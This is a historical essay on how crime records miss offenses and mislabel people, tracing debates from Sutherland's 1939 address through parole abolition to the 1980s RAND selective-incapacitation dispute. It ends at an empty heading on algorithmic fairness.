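In December 1939 the sociologist Edwin Sutherland told a meeting of sociologists and economists in Philadelphia that crime statistics left out almost all the crimes of businessmen and professionals. Earlier researchers, such as the Gluecks in their follow-up of reformatory inmates, had looked for unrecorded crime among former prisoners. According to *American Sociology*, Sutherland's talk was one of the few presidential addresses by a sociologist to reach the front pages of the newspapers. It also counts against the claim that fear of missed crimes belongs to the right.

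Sutherland (1940), in *White-Collar Criminality*, noted that fewer than 2 percent of the people sent to prison in a year came from the upper class, by which he meant respected business and professional people. Most criminologists concluded that crime came from poverty, or from the feeblemindedness and slum neighborhoods they associated with it. Sutherland answered that their samples were biased because the criminal courts dealt mainly with the poor. For example, the Federal Trade Commission had recently ordered several car companies to stop advertising 6 percent interest on installment plans when the real rate was 11 percent. A prosecutor could have treated this as fraud, but the companies received only the order and never appeared in the crime figures.

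Sutherland's best evidence concerned theft by employees. In one series of embezzlements known to a surety company, 90 percent were never prosecuted, because a trial would have made it harder to recover the money. Court files therefore missed most of these crimes, even though the victims usually had conclusive evidence. Much of his other evidence was weaker. He quoted politicians' unflattering remarks about business and cited a 1908 report that three-quarters of the banks examined over three months had violated the law in some way. He called such items illustrations rather than proof, and admitted that nobody had an accurate comparison of crime in the two classes.

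To correct the records, Sutherland proposed counting conduct as criminal if a court would probably convict, whether or not anyone had prosecuted. This method finds more of the crimes missing from the records, but it also risks false labels because the accused have had no chance to answer the evidence. Illinois parole officers ran a similar risk when they sent men back to prison on suspicion. Sutherland required reliable evidence and the same standard for the upper and lower classes. He pointed out that criminologists already accepted the life histories of pickpockets whom no court had convicted.

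Sutherland did not declare a party in the address and said he had no interest in "reforming anything except criminology". But he blamed the class bias of the courts and the influence of business over legislation. He noted that Congress rejected 140 bills on pure food and drugs between 1879 and 1906 because the people they would have affected were important. His complaint about privilege fits the older meaning of the left, but calling him a man of the left on this basis is an inference.

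### What people admitted in surveys

Sutherland's work encouraged other researchers to measure hidden crime by asking people what they had done. Thornberry and Krohn (2000), in *The Self-Report Method for Measuring Delinquency and Crime*, describe the early results. Austin Porterfield took 55 offenses from the juvenile court records of 2,049 young people around Fort Worth, Texas, and asked 337 students at three colleges whether they had committed any of them. Every student had committed at least one. The students' offenses were as serious as those in the court records, though less frequent, and few of the students had had any contact with the authorities.

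In 1947 James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle published a survey of 1,698 adults. Sixty-four percent of the men and 29 percent of the women admitted to at least one felony committed before age 16. Wallerstein and Wyle concluded that the people who got caught were mainly unlucky.

Neither study used a representative sample. In the late 1950s James Short and Ivan Nye surveyed high school students in six communities with more careful methods and found few significant differences in delinquency between those from richer and poorer families. Most studies over the next decade found at most a weak link with class, whereas the official records showed a strong one. If the surveys were accurate, the police and courts were detecting the offenses of poor children far more often than those of rich ones.

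But the surveys had measurement problems too. Short and Nye's questions covered no violence, and the most serious theft they asked about was of something worth less than two dollars. The highest frequency a boy could report was "often", so one who stole every month looked the same as one who stole every day. Around 1980, Delbert Elliott and Suzanne Ageton included serious offenses and let young people report the actual number they had committed. The results were closer to official statistics. The early surveys are therefore better evidence about minor delinquency than about robbery or assault.

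Official records can miss nearly all offenses and still identify many of the most frequent offenders, which helps explain how both kinds of data could be partly right. In a 1946 study of caseworkers' files on a group of boys, fewer than 1.5 percent of the violations had led to an official complaint. If each offense independently had a 1.5 percent chance of producing a complaint, a boy who committed five offenses would have about a 7 percent chance of getting a record, and a boy who committed 50 would have about a 53 percent chance.

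The politics of this research are better documented than Sutherland's. In *Discovery of Hidden Crime*, a history of the surveys, Kivivuori (2011) finds that the method developed alongside a moral argument. The surveys' early promoters argued that it was unfair to punish the few offenders who were caught harshly when so many others escaped detection. The Gluecks had drawn the opposite conclusion from hidden crime and wanted longer custody.

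Critics who agree that records miss a great deal of crime can therefore want opposite things, depending on whose crime they have in mind. Someone thinking of parolees who escape arrest will want more supervision, while someone thinking of embezzlers and college students may want prosecutors to pursue them, or may want courts to be more lenient with the poor people they already punish.

### *Struggle for Justice*

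By 1970 every state and the federal government had some form of indeterminate sentencing, according to Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003). The most influential attack on it from the left was *Struggle for Justice* (1971), written by a working party of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. The working party, which included several convicts, argued that a century of prison reform had made matters worse for prisoners.

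The American Friends Service Committee described its work in 1971 as an effort to bring "radical reform" to criminal justice, and its *Perspectives on AFSC's Criminal Justice Programs* (1977) based that work on the Quaker belief that there is something of God in every person. In a March 1972 review of the committee's book *Struggle for Justice* for The New York Review of Books, the writer Jessica Mitford quoted its view that nobody could construct a just system of criminal justice in an unjust society.

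The working party mainly attacked the idea that prisons should treat offenders as hospitals treat patients. Under that idea, a parole board releases a prisoner once he seems cured, so he has to persuade the board that he has changed. Mitford repeated a former convict's account of a man in San Quentin serving one to fifteen years for burglary. A first offender could normally expect parole after about a year, but for eight years the board refused to set a release date for this man because he would not attend group therapy, and he escaped in the ninth year.

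California was supposed to be the model of the treatment approach. While its prisons introduced group therapy and similar programs, the median time served before first release rose from 20 months to 36 over two decades. About 40 percent of parolees still went back to prison, which the critics took as proof that treatment had failed. They distrusted nearly everything else about the prison system but accepted its recidivism figures when these helped their argument. The 40 percent figure depends on how strictly officers supervise parolees as well as on what parolees do, a weakness Van Vechten had pointed out in Illinois.

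As Mitford presents it, *Struggle for Justice* attacked the system's aims more than false labels. Boards and therapists rewarded prisoners for industry, cleanliness and obedience, which are different from not committing crimes. The working party also wanted to legalize vagrancy, prostitution and drug addiction, which would have kept many events that had really happened out of the files. For the remaining offenses, it proposed abolishing parole and imposing short, uniform, fixed sentences, openly called punishment, followed by release without supervision.

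Three years later, Criminological Research Associates, a group of researchers in Berkeley, connected this proposal to unequal detection. Their report *Rehabilitating Parole* (1974), written for a federal law enforcement agency, recommended abolishing parole and releasing prisoners unconditionally, partly because of a growing recognition that poverty is linked much more closely to punishment than to crime. Sutherland and the surveys had suggested the same conclusion, and here it supported leaving former prisoners alone. Mitford was on the group's board of advisers.

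### Forty suicides among 12,000 patients

The lawyer Andrew von Hirsch supplied the campaign with a mathematical argument. He was executive director of the Committee for the Study of Incarceration, whose members included the civil liberties lawyer Alan Dershowitz and Eleanor Holmes Norton, then head of New York City's human rights commission. Its chairman, Charles Goodell, was a former Republican senator with liberal views, so even this committee cannot easily be assigned to one party.

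von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, asked whether the state should keep people locked up beyond their punishment because it expects them to commit serious crimes. He complained that research on prediction tables had concentrated on how many future offenders a table identified and neglected how many harmless people it picked out along with them. When the behavior is rare, he argued, the harmless people will greatly outnumber the dangerous ones.

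He took his example from a 1954 article by the psychologist Albert Rosen. A hospital has 12,000 mental patients, of whom 40 will kill themselves. Suppose a test correctly classifies 75 percent of the patients who will kill themselves and 75 percent of those who won't. It finds 30 of the 40 suicidal patients, but it also wrongly flags 2,990 of the other 11,960. The hospital can raise the test's threshold to flag fewer patients wrongly, but it will then miss more of the suicidal ones.

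| Non-suicidal patients correctly cleared | Suicidal patients found, out of 40 | Patients wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | 2,990 | 100 |
| 90% | 24 | 1,196 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Even the strictest threshold, which correctly clears 99.5 percent of harmless people, finds only one of the 40 and wrongly flags 60 patients, so nearly everyone it flags is harmless.

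Violence among released offenders was almost as hard to predict. Ernst Wenk and James Robison had studied young men from the California Youth Authority, which ran the state's institutions for young offenders. Only 2.4 percent returned to custody for a violent offense within 15 months of release. A psychologist who worked with the data estimated that a prediction formula could identify half of these men, with eight false positives for every man it correctly identified. If the authorities applied it to 1,000 men, they would confine 108 to stop 12 of the 24 who would otherwise return for violence.

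Von Hirsch considered two solutions. The authorities could apply the formula only to high-risk groups. The highest-risk group was men whom staff had referred to a psychiatrist because they seemed potentially violent. Only 6.2 percent of them returned for violence, and the group accounted for 15 percent of the violence in the sample. Alternatively, the authorities could predict any parole violation, since almost 40 percent of the men had one. Those forecasts would be much more accurate, but most of the violations they predicted would be too minor to justify long confinement.

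Von Hirsch added that the mistaken confinement of harmless people would be hard to detect. If the state releases a dangerous man, he may commit a crime that gets into the newspapers, but a harmless man kept in prison has no chance to show that he was harmless. Officials therefore see evidence of only one kind of error, and they risk their careers by releasing people but seldom by holding them. Von Hirsch did not think any reduction in crime, however large, could justify confining harmless people. He compared preventive confinement to lowering the standard of proof in criminal trials, which he considered unacceptable if it would convict more innocent people, whatever the gain in public safety.

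These arguments all concern prediction error. In Rosen's example everyone knows which patients killed themselves, and the argument would hold even with perfect records. Von Hirsch came closest to discussing label error when he remarked that whether violence occurs and reaches the statistics depends partly on "the victim, the bystanders, the police, the magistrate", but he did not work out how this would affect his figures.

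Undetected violence could change von Hirsch's figures considerably. Suppose that, besides the 24 men who returned to custody, another 24 of the 1,000 committed violence that nobody traced to them, and that the formula identified half of these too. Twelve of the 96 apparent false positives would then be men who had in fact been violent, and the ratio of harmless to violent men among those confined would fall from 8 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. Most of the people confined would still be harmless, so von Hirsch's conclusion would hold, though in a weaker form, even if only half of the violent men were detected. If instead some of the 24 recorded men were innocent, the true ratio would be worse than he thought.

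His argument also applied more easily to extra confinement than to ordinary parole. In his model, a man has already served the full punishment for his crime before the state decides to hold him longer. Under a sentence of one year to life, there is no fixed point at which the punishment ends, so a parole board can say it is merely declining to release someone early. The committee's 1976 report, *Doing Justice*, tried to establish such a point by calling for sentences in proportion to the seriousness of the crime.

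### The federal board's defense

The federal parole board thought it could answer the charge of arbitrariness without giving up prediction. In the early 1970s it adopted the Salient Factor Score, which gave prisoners points for signs of lower risk, such as few previous convictions, no earlier parole revocation, no history of heroin dependence and recent work. The board combined the score with a rating of how serious the crime was, and a published table showed the usual range of months served for each combination. For a crime of moderate severity, prisoners with the lowest scores could expect to serve about twice as long as those with the highest.

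Two of the tool's designers knew the objections well. Leslie Wilkins sat on the Committee for the Study of Incarceration, and von Hirsch had relied on his warning that classifying a harmless person as a likely criminal may do more damage than the opposite mistake. Don Gottfredson had built an earlier table for California. When he tested it on 2,132 parolees, the worst-scoring third included 46 percent of all parole violators, and 33 percent of the men in that third did not violate. This is far better than eight false positives for each true positive, largely because parole violations of all kinds are much more common than violence.

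The Salient Factor Score also predicted a broad category of failure that included returns to prison for breaking parole rules as well as new sentences. It therefore had the same problem Ohlin had described with warrants.

The board argued that the guidelines would make decisions more consistent. Under the old practice, two men with similar crimes and histories could serve very different terms because they had appeared before different officials, and they might never learn why. Now officials had to start from the same table and give written reasons for going outside it, and prisoners could work out roughly when to expect release. This was a substantial improvement for prisoners, but it did nothing about label error. If the police have watched one man more closely than another, officials who apply the table consistently will treat the two differently every time, even if they have behaved alike.

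The guidelines also made the board easier to replace. Almost everything in the score was known when a judge passed sentence. If the board could use a table to set most release dates soon after a prisoner arrived, a legislature could reasonably ask why the judge should not announce the date in court.

### Martinson and Wilson

The best-known attack on rehabilitation came from Robert Martinson, a left-wing sociologist whose work proved most useful to the right. *Incarceration as Incapacitation* (2018), an essay in American Affairs, follows his career. He had belonged to a Trotskyist youth group and spent nearly 40 days in custody in Mississippi as a Freedom Rider, one of the activists who defied segregation on interstate buses. New York's Republican governor, Nelson Rockefeller, had set up a committee on repeat offending, and its researchers collected studies of rehabilitation programs published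 between 1945 and 1967. Martinson joined them as an analyst.

In 1974 Martinson published his own summary in *The Public Interest*, a journal co-edited by the neoconservative Irving Kristol. He wrote that, with few exceptions, the programs had "no appreciable effect on recidivism". Politicians and officials shortened this to "nothing works". Opponents of the existing system on both left and right quoted it, and the attorney general under Presidents Nixon and Ford reportedly took it seriously.

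The psychologist Ted Palmer reexamined the studies Martinson had cited and found that 48 percent had reported positive or partly positive results. Martinson had grouped programs by type, such as individual counseling, and found that no type worked nearly every time. That is a demanding standard, and Palmer's result would matter more to a board choosing a program for a particular prisoner. Martinson replied that the public wanted to know whether rehabilitation could lower the crime rate, not whether one group of prisoners did better than another. By the end of the decade he had withdrawn his conclusion, but few people noticed.

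Martinson and Palmer disagreed about how to interpret the programs' results. In the exchange as American Affairs reports it, neither man asked how often the studies had missed new crimes. But Martinson, a socialist who believed that prisons "must gradually be torn down," had a plan for replacing them that depended on detection. Each agent would secretly watch one former offender, with no duty except to catch that person committing another crime. The plan was meant to raise the detection rate as far as possible. Kristol thought it impractical and suggested calling the agents Big Brothers.

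James Q. Wilson was a conservative political scientist who regularly advised Republican presidents, and he had brought Martinson's article to *The Public Interest*. In *Thinking about Crime* (1975), Wilson argued that governments do not know how to remove the causes of crime or reform the people who commit it, but they can isolate offenders, who cannot rob the public while they are in prison. He relied on an estimate by Reuel and Shlomo Shinnar that crime would fall by two-thirds if everyone convicted of a major offense served three years. Wilson wrote that the reduction would be considerable even if this estimate was double the true figure.

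Wilson complained that judges gave too many convicted offenders probation or suspended sentences. He cared more about whether offenders went to prison than about how long they stayed. Like the Chicago editorials of 1935, his complaint was mainly about what officials did with known offenders.

Wilson's argument took account of missed cases indirectly, through the number of crimes each prisoner would have committed if free. Von Hirsch had used uncertainty about that number for the opposite purpose. In a footnote, he observed that for most types of crime the courts convict and imprison only a small percentage of offenders, so locking them up may add little protection. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and convicts 50 burglars. If those 50 committed all the burglaries, at 20 each, imprisoning them for the year would prevent almost all of them. If 500 people committed two burglaries each,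 imprisoning 50 of them would prevent only 100. The conviction records would be the same in both cases. Wilson's policy works much better in the first case, and later research on selective incapacitation was largely an attempt to find out which case the United States resembled.

### Three laws against discretion

By the mid-1970s parole boards had few defenders outside the prison system. American Affairs describes a "pincer movement" in which the right attacked rehabilitation as ineffective and the left attacked it as too effective a means of control. If prisons exist to isolate and punish, as Wilson reasoned, they have little need for parole boards to decide when an inmate has reformed. In 1975 Maine became the first state to abolish parole.

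California followed with the Uniform Determinate Sentencing Act of 1976. The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and the Prisoners' Union supported it because they expected fairer and more accountable sentencing, especially for racial minorities. Police organizations and conservative politicians supported it because it would stop the parole board from releasing prisoners early and they expected longer terms. Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, signed it. The act declared that "the purpose of imprisonment for crime is punishment" and gave judges a choice of a lower, middle or upper term for most offenses. Prisoners could earn up to a third off their terms for good behavior.

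The two sides agreed on who should lose power, but they had not settled how long people should serve. *Struggle for Justice* had called for fixed and much shorter sentences. California's new law let the legislature set sentence lengths and change them at any time.

Illinois, where Burgess had built his table half a century earlier, ended parole release for crimes committed from February 1978. It had used prediction tables longer than any other state, but it no longer needed them to decide when new prisoners would go home. The new law combined two projects. David Fogel, a state official, had promoted fixed terms as a way to treat prisoners fairly, while the Republican governor, James Thompson, wanted a new category of serious felonies with a minimum of six years and no probation. Good behavior could cut a fixed term in half.

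At the federal level, the alliance included two prominent senators, Edward Kennedy and Strom Thurmond. Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, had sponsored sentencing bills since 1975 and considered the wide differences between judges' sentences unjust. Thurmond, a South Carolina Republican who had once run for president as a segregationist, wanted firmer punishment. Both backed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Ronald Reagan signed. It created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for judges and abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward. Prisoners would serve at least about 85 percent of their sentences.

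Supporters did not need to agree about label error in any of these three cases. Liberals could vote for fixed terms because boards were unpredictable, and conservatives because boards were lenient. The alliance might have been harder to hold together if the question had been how many parolees committed undetected crimes.

### Prison terms after the reforms

California's legislature began increasing the penalties almost at once. In 1977 it added circumstances that could lengthen a term. In 1978 it raised the middle and upper terms for violent felonies. The act had kept one year of parole supervision after release, and the legislature also extended that to three years in 1978. The state had 17,338 prisoners at the end of 1977 and 155,276 at the end of 1997, almost nine times as many. Brown, who later returned as governor, said he had not paid enough attention to the incentive that an indeterminate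 sentence gives prisoners.

Recorded failure on parole rose too. By one count, 28 percent of California parolees returned to prison within three years in 1978, and 87 percent did in 1988. The longer supervision alone would have raised the rate, and the figures do not show how much of the increase came from new crime.

The typical federal felony offender sentenced in 1984 served just under 25 months, while one sentenced in 2002 served almost 50. Part of this increase came from the end of parole and the new guidelines, and part from the mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes that Congress passed in 1986.

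These results support the view that the right prevailed. Conservatives had asked for longer and more certain terms and got them in California and the federal courts. Liberal supporters of the reforms got fixed dates and limits on officials' discretion, but not the short sentences that were supposed to go with them. American Affairs puts much of the responsibility on Wilson, who it says helped to build mass incarceration "out of the rubble of Martinson's career".

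The abolition of parole is harder to blame for the growth of imprisonment across the country. At least 20 states abolished their parole boards, according to *The Future of Parole Release* (Rhine, Petersilia and Reitz, 2016). But between 1980 and 2009, prison populations grew faster in the states that kept discretionary release, as a group, than in the others. This does not prove that parole boards caused the growth, because the two groups of states differed in other ways, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if ending parole had been the main cause. Rhine and colleagues suggest that board members face few consequences for keeping someone in prison too long, but may face a catastrophe if one person they release commits a terrible crime. Von Hirsch had anticipated this explanation in 1972.

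Fixed sentences could also come with restraint in the use of prison, as they did in Minnesota. The state replaced parole release with sentencing guidelines in 1980 and told the commission that wrote them to consider how many prisoners its prisons could hold. Its imprisonment rate remained among the lowest in the country. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson wrote in the early 1980s that such guidelines emphasized the seriousness of the crime and limited the role of prediction, partly because of doubts about forecasting.

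Rising crime is an obvious rival explanation for the growth in imprisonment, and Harcourt lists it alongside media attention, racial hostility and the war on drugs. But the number of prisoners fell by more than 25,000 in the 1960s, when crime rose steeply, and prosecutors filed more felony cases between 1994 and 2008 although crime was declining. Crime may still have had a delayed effect by making voters angry and politicians willing to build prisons. The legal scholar John Pfaff, whose work American Affairs considers the best explanation available, attributes most of the growth to prosecutors, who sent more people to prison for fairly short terms. California offers some support for this, since its prison admissions rose from 32.4 to 39.2 per 100,000 residents between 1977 and 1978, before the longer sentences could have had much effect.

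The left's defeat was therefore clearest where legislatures set the new prison terms, and the coalition against parole was at most one cause of the nationwide rise in imprisonment. The campaign also did not end prediction. Harcourt finds that over the century the statistical tools used in criminal law came to rely on fewer facts about a person's background and more on the criminal record. This change removed factors that Burgess had scored, such as nationality and "social type", but made the forecasts depend more on whom the police had caught.

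## Counting missed crimes and false arrests, 1979–1990

In 1951 Lloyd Ohlin could only guess that missed crimes and innocent rule-breakers roughly balanced out in the Illinois warrants. Around 1980 criminologists began to compare the two errors directly. Some wanted a fair test of prison programs after Martinson's review, and others wanted to know how much crime longer sentences would prevent. To answer either question, they had to decide how closely the records matched what people had done.

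### Arrest, conviction or return to prison

In *On Recidivism*, a federally funded report, Maltz (1981) divided the mistakes in criminal records into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission falsely labels someone a repeat offender because of an arrest for a crime he did not commit. An error of omission is a missed case, such as a guilty person who is never convicted.

Maltz listed causes of both false arrests and missed crimes. The police may harass former prisoners to make them leave the area, look for suspects in files of past offenders, or arrest someone on weak grounds because they are under pressure to solve a crime. A man who once molested a child but has stopped may face arrest whenever someone molests a child nearby. A guilty person may avoid conviction by testifying against others, repaying the victim in return for dropped charges, or entering a diversion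 program instead of going to trial. Some cases also drag on until the witnesses give up.

Researchers had no agreed way of choosing between these errors. Maltz reviewed about ninety studies, some of which used several definitions of failure. Thirty-nine counted returns to prison, 26 counted technical violations, 22 counted new convictions and 20 counted arrests. Some states counted parolees who had disappeared as successes because nobody had recorded a failure, and only one of the states Maltz's team visited counted a return to prison elsewhere in the country. One official admitted that parole officers were under great pressure not to send people back because the prisons were full. This pressure could lower the recorded failure rate.

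Maltz relied on Blumstein and Cohen's *Estimation of Individual Crime Rates from Arrest Records* (1979) when choosing between arrests and convictions. They studied 5,338 adults arrested for serious crimes in Washington, D.C., in 1973, whose histories included 32,868 arrests. James Q. Wilson helped them get the data from the FBI. Only 27 percent of the arrests had led to a recorded conviction, close to the 30 percent in the city's court figures for 1974. Anyone who assumed that every unconvicted person was innocent would have to treat about 70 percent of the arrests as false labels.

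Blumstein and Cohen rejected that assumption, writing that nonconviction was "by no means synonymous with innocence". They cited two studies of arrest outcomes in Washington and New York. Few of the arrests that did not lead to conviction had ended in acquittal. Most had been dismissed or sent to juvenile court or a diversion program. Cases were often dismissed because a witness who knew the defendant would not cooperate, the police had broken procedural rules, or the courts had more important cases waiting. Blumstein and Cohen judged that truly false arrests were a far less serious problem than the crimes a conviction standard would miss.

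This evidence shows that many dismissals had little to do with innocence, but it does not measure how many of the arrested people were innocent. A witness may refuse to testify out of loyalty or fear, or because the accusation was untrue. The evidence also does not show whether false arrests affected different groups equally. About 92 percent of the people in the Washington data were nonwhite, compared with 71 percent of the city's population, and no one could tell from the files how much of that gap came from differences in conduct.

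Blumstein and Cohen accepted that the presumption of innocence rules out treating a named person's unproved arrest as a crime. For statistics about large groups, they thought researchers should weigh missed crimes against false arrests, and Maltz agreed. Risk assessment tools make this distinction hard to maintain because officials use group statistics to decide what happens to a named person.

This worked example counts the errors that result from each choice. Of 1,000 released prisoners, 400 commit a new crime. The police arrest 240 of those 400 and 20 of the other 600. As in the Washington court figures, 30 percent of arrests lead to conviction and 10 percent to a sentence of confinement. The other numbers are invented. In the last row, parole officers also return 60 other people to prison for breaking rules, 20 of whom have committed a new crime.

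| Event that counts as failure | People recorded | False labels | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 260 | 20 | 160 |
| Conviction | 78 | 1 | 323 |
| Prison for a new crime | 26 | 0 | 374 |
| Any return to prison | 86 | 40 | 354 |

Counting convictions instead of arrests removes 19 false labels but adds 163 missed cases. A researcher should therefore prefer convictions only if one false label is worse than about nine missed cases. Someone who took literally William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer would narrowly prefer convictions. The choice also depends on how often police and courts make mistakes. If the police had wrongly arrested 60 people and the courts had convicted three of them, the break-even point would fall to about three missed cases.

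In this example, counting every return to prison produces more errors of both kinds than counting convictions, although returns to prison were the most common measure in Maltz's survey. Maltz recommended counting arrests for the time being, partly because the data were easier to get. To compare groups of parolees, he preferred to count parole violations because, as Ohlin had noted, technical violations often hid new crimes. He would rather have counted only arrests that a prosecutor pursued, but most prosecutors kept that information in handwritten folders.

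### Asking prisoners what they had done

Even arrest records miss most crimes, which makes it hard to estimate how much crime a prison sentence prevents. Blumstein and Cohen tried to calculate how many crimes people committed from how often they were arrested. People whose last arrest was for robbery averaged about 0.13 robbery arrests a year, before any adjustment for time in custody. That implies 1.3 robberies a year if the police make an arrest for one robbery in ten, and 6.5 if they make an arrest for one in fifty. The method also assumes that false arrests are rare and that every offender runs the same risk of arrest. Blumstein and Cohen admitted that the second assumption ignores any professionals who commit many crimes and seldom get caught.

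In *Selective Incapacitation*, Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982) used the other available method, asking offenders about their own crimes. They worked at RAND, a research organization in California, with a federal grant, and used a survey of about 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas. Half of the men who admitted to robberies had committed fewer than 5 a year, but a tenth had committed more than 87. For burglary, the figures were 6 and 230.

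Greenwood and Abrahamse looked for facts that would identify the most active offenders. They gave each man one point for each of seven factors: a previous conviction for the same type of crime, a conviction before age 16, time in a state or federal juvenile institution, more than half of the previous two years in custody, heroin or barbiturate use in those two years, heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile, and employment for less than half of the two years. They predicted a low rate of offending for men with 0 or 1 point, a medium rate for those with 2 or 3, and a high rate for those with 4 or more.

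| State | Robberies a year: low | Medium | High | Burglaries a year: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.2 | 11.0 | 30.9 | 12.6 | 87.6 | 156.3 |
| Michigan | 6.1 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 71.6 | 34.0 | 101.4 |
| Texas | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 51.1 |

The scale separated the robbers well in California, but in Michigan the 25 burglars with the lowest scores reported twice as many burglaries as the men in the middle group.

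To estimate how many crimes a sentencing policy prevents, Greenwood and Abrahamse adapted the kind of model on which Wilson had relied. Let λ be the number of crimes an offender commits in a year of freedom, *q* the chance that a crime leads to arrest and conviction, *J* the chance that a conviction leads to custody, and *S* the average time served in years. Offenders then commit the following fraction of the crimes they would commit if nobody ever locked them up:

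1 / (1 + λ*qJS*)

With ten crimes a year, a 3 percent chance of conviction, a 50 percent chance of custody and two years served, the fraction is 1/1.3, so prison prevents 23 percent of the crimes. With the same chances and time served, prison would prevent 6 percent of robberies by California's low-scoring robbers, who commit 2.2 a year, and 48 percent of those by high-scoring robbers, who commit 30.9. A state could therefore prevent more crime with the same number of cells by holding high-scoring robbers longer and releasing low-scoring ones sooner, a policy called selective incapacitation.

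Greenwood and Abrahamse calculated that selective incapacitation, which gives longer terms to offenders predicted to commit the most crimes, could reduce robbery in California by 15 percent while the number of people in custody for robbery fell by 5 percent. Lengthening every robber's term equally would require 25 percent more prisoners for the same result. In their other cases, selective incapacitation would also require more prisoners. Reducing burglary in California by 15 percent would take 7 percent more, and reducing robbery in Texas by 10 percent would take 30 percent more, because prisoners there reported so few crimes.

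### The honesty of the answers

These projections depend on prisoners having told the truth about crimes that nobody else had linked to them. The RAND researchers checked each man's answers against one another and against official records, and reported no bias by age, race, type of conviction or amount of crime admitted.

Von Hirsch and Gottfredson replied in a law review article that records could confirm only crimes that had led to an arrest or conviction. The most active men had admitted to many times more crimes than that, and nobody could check the rest. Such men might hide crimes, or might invent them to seem tough. Honest answers would also be harder to get a second time, once prisoners heard that RAND wanted to use the answers to decide who should serve longer.

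If the high-scoring California robbers had exaggerated, committing about 10 robberies a year instead of the 31 they claimed, the policy in the example above would prevent 24 percent of their crimes rather than 48 percent. Self-reports were supposed to recover the missed cases, but they could also introduce false labels.

Von Hirsch and Gottfredson also doubted that robbers in custody resembled robbers in general. Greenwood answered that this would be a fair criticism only if there were evidence of a large group of offenders who escaped arrest and prison altogether. But even without such a group, prisoners will report higher rates than robbers as a whole, because people who rob more often are more likely to be caught. By RAND's figures, a robbery in California had a 2.6 percent chance of putting the robber in custody. If each robbery carries that risk independently, a man who commits one a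 year has a 2.6 percent chance of being in the next survey, compared with about 54 percent for a man who commits 30.

RAND had taken both the seven facts and the crime rates from men describing their own pasts, so the scale had not yet predicted anything. A judge would have to find the seven facts in official files, which often say little about whether a man used heroin or had a job. Jan and Marcia Chaiken, who had worked on the same RAND survey, tested the use of official records in 1983. According to von Hirsch and Gottfredson, they found that five of the seven facts either did not appear in the records or had no predictive value when taken from them.

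Fairness was also at issue, since a man could serve longer because he had been out of work. Greenwood and Abrahamse acknowledged that people would disagree about whether courts should use employment, drug use or juvenile records in sentencing. They replied that reports to judges already contained such facts, along with less predictive ones.

Christy Visher reanalyzed the survey for *Criminal Careers and "Career Criminals"*, a 1986 collection edited by Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues. Gottfredson and Gottfredson warned in another paper in that collection, *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, that researchers often checked the reliability of the facts they used as predictors but neglected the reliability of the outcome. They compared this to measuring a table with an elastic yardstick. In 1987, Greenwood and Susan Turner acknowledged the difficulty in the subtitle of a new report, *Selective incapacitation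 revisited: Why the high-rate offenders are hard to predict*.

### The people wrongly classified

Even if every prisoner had told the truth, the scale would have misclassified many of them. Using Greenwood's data, von Hirsch and Gottfredson calculated that 56 percent of the men the scale classed as high-rate offenders had reported low or medium rates. Of the men it classed as low or medium, 16 percent had reported high rates. At those rates, if the scale classed 300 of 1,000 men as high-rate, it would be wrong about 168 of them and would miss 112 of the 244 who were truly high-rate. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson complained that the RAND report did not state these error rates clearly, and pointed readers to a similar criticism by Blackmore and Welsh (1983), in *Selective Incapacitation*.

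Greenwood and Abrahamse admitted that such mistakes were a legitimate concern, but thought they should be compared with those in existing sentences. Judges already tried to guess who was dangerous, they argued, and mistakenly gave heavy sentences to even more low-rate offenders. In California, 47 percent of the high-scoring robbers in custody had gone to prison rather than to a local jail, compared with 12 percent of the low-scoring ones. Once in prison, however, both groups served about 50 months. This is a reasonable defense against someone who wants judges to keep predicting by instinct, but a weaker one against von Hirsch, who wanted sentences to depend on the seriousness of the crime.

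The sociologist David Greenberg had made the moral objection in 1975, in *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment*. He used the records of 5,910 men paroled in California in 1967. Suppose the state had instead refused to release the men with the worst scores on its prediction scale. Of those men, 87 percent did not return to prison with a new felony sentence within two years. Choosing prisoners at random would have given 88 percent. Greenberg observed that a government can vaccinate millions of children against polio without worrying that few of them would have caught it, because an injection does little harm. Imprisonment does great harm, so anyone who ignores the people held by mistake is assuming that their suffering does not count.

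By Greenberg's count, the state would have held 6.7 men who did not return to prison for every one who did. As with von Hirsch's figures, undetected crime would lower that ratio. If only a third of those who committed new felonies had gone back to prison for them, the state would have held about 1.6 men who committed no new felony for every one who did. Greenberg knew that records were incomplete and wrote of men who had not offended again "so far as we know", but he did not estimate how many had offended without being caught.

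Despite their different conclusions, both sides in the RAND dispute thought that arrests missed most robberies and accepted that the scale would misclassify people. Their main factual disagreement was over whether prisoners' answers could replace the missing records. The critics' doubts about those answers did not all favor one side. If prisoners had exaggerated their crimes, even more of the men the scale picked out were less dangerous than they looked, but if they had concealed crimes, some of the 56 percent were in fact high-rate offenders.

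They disagreed more sharply about how much harm a mistake does, and von Hirsch and Gottfredson connected that disagreement to politics. Prediction had lost support in the 1970s, the two wrote, because its many false negatives discouraged "law-and-order advocates" while its false positives "deeply disturbed civil libertarians". No one else in this dispute came so close to claiming that a critic's politics predicts which error the critic fears. But they were describing errors in forecasts rather than in records, and named nobody on either side. Gottfredson himself was not simply a supporter or an opponent of prediction, since he had helped design the federal parole board's score.

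Better data could have shown whether the RAND scale worked. But Greenwood and Abrahamse also expected people to object to sentencing offenders for crimes they might commit in the future, and even a complete count of past crimes would not resolve that objection.

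## Arrest records and the dispute over algorithmic fairness, 2016–2026

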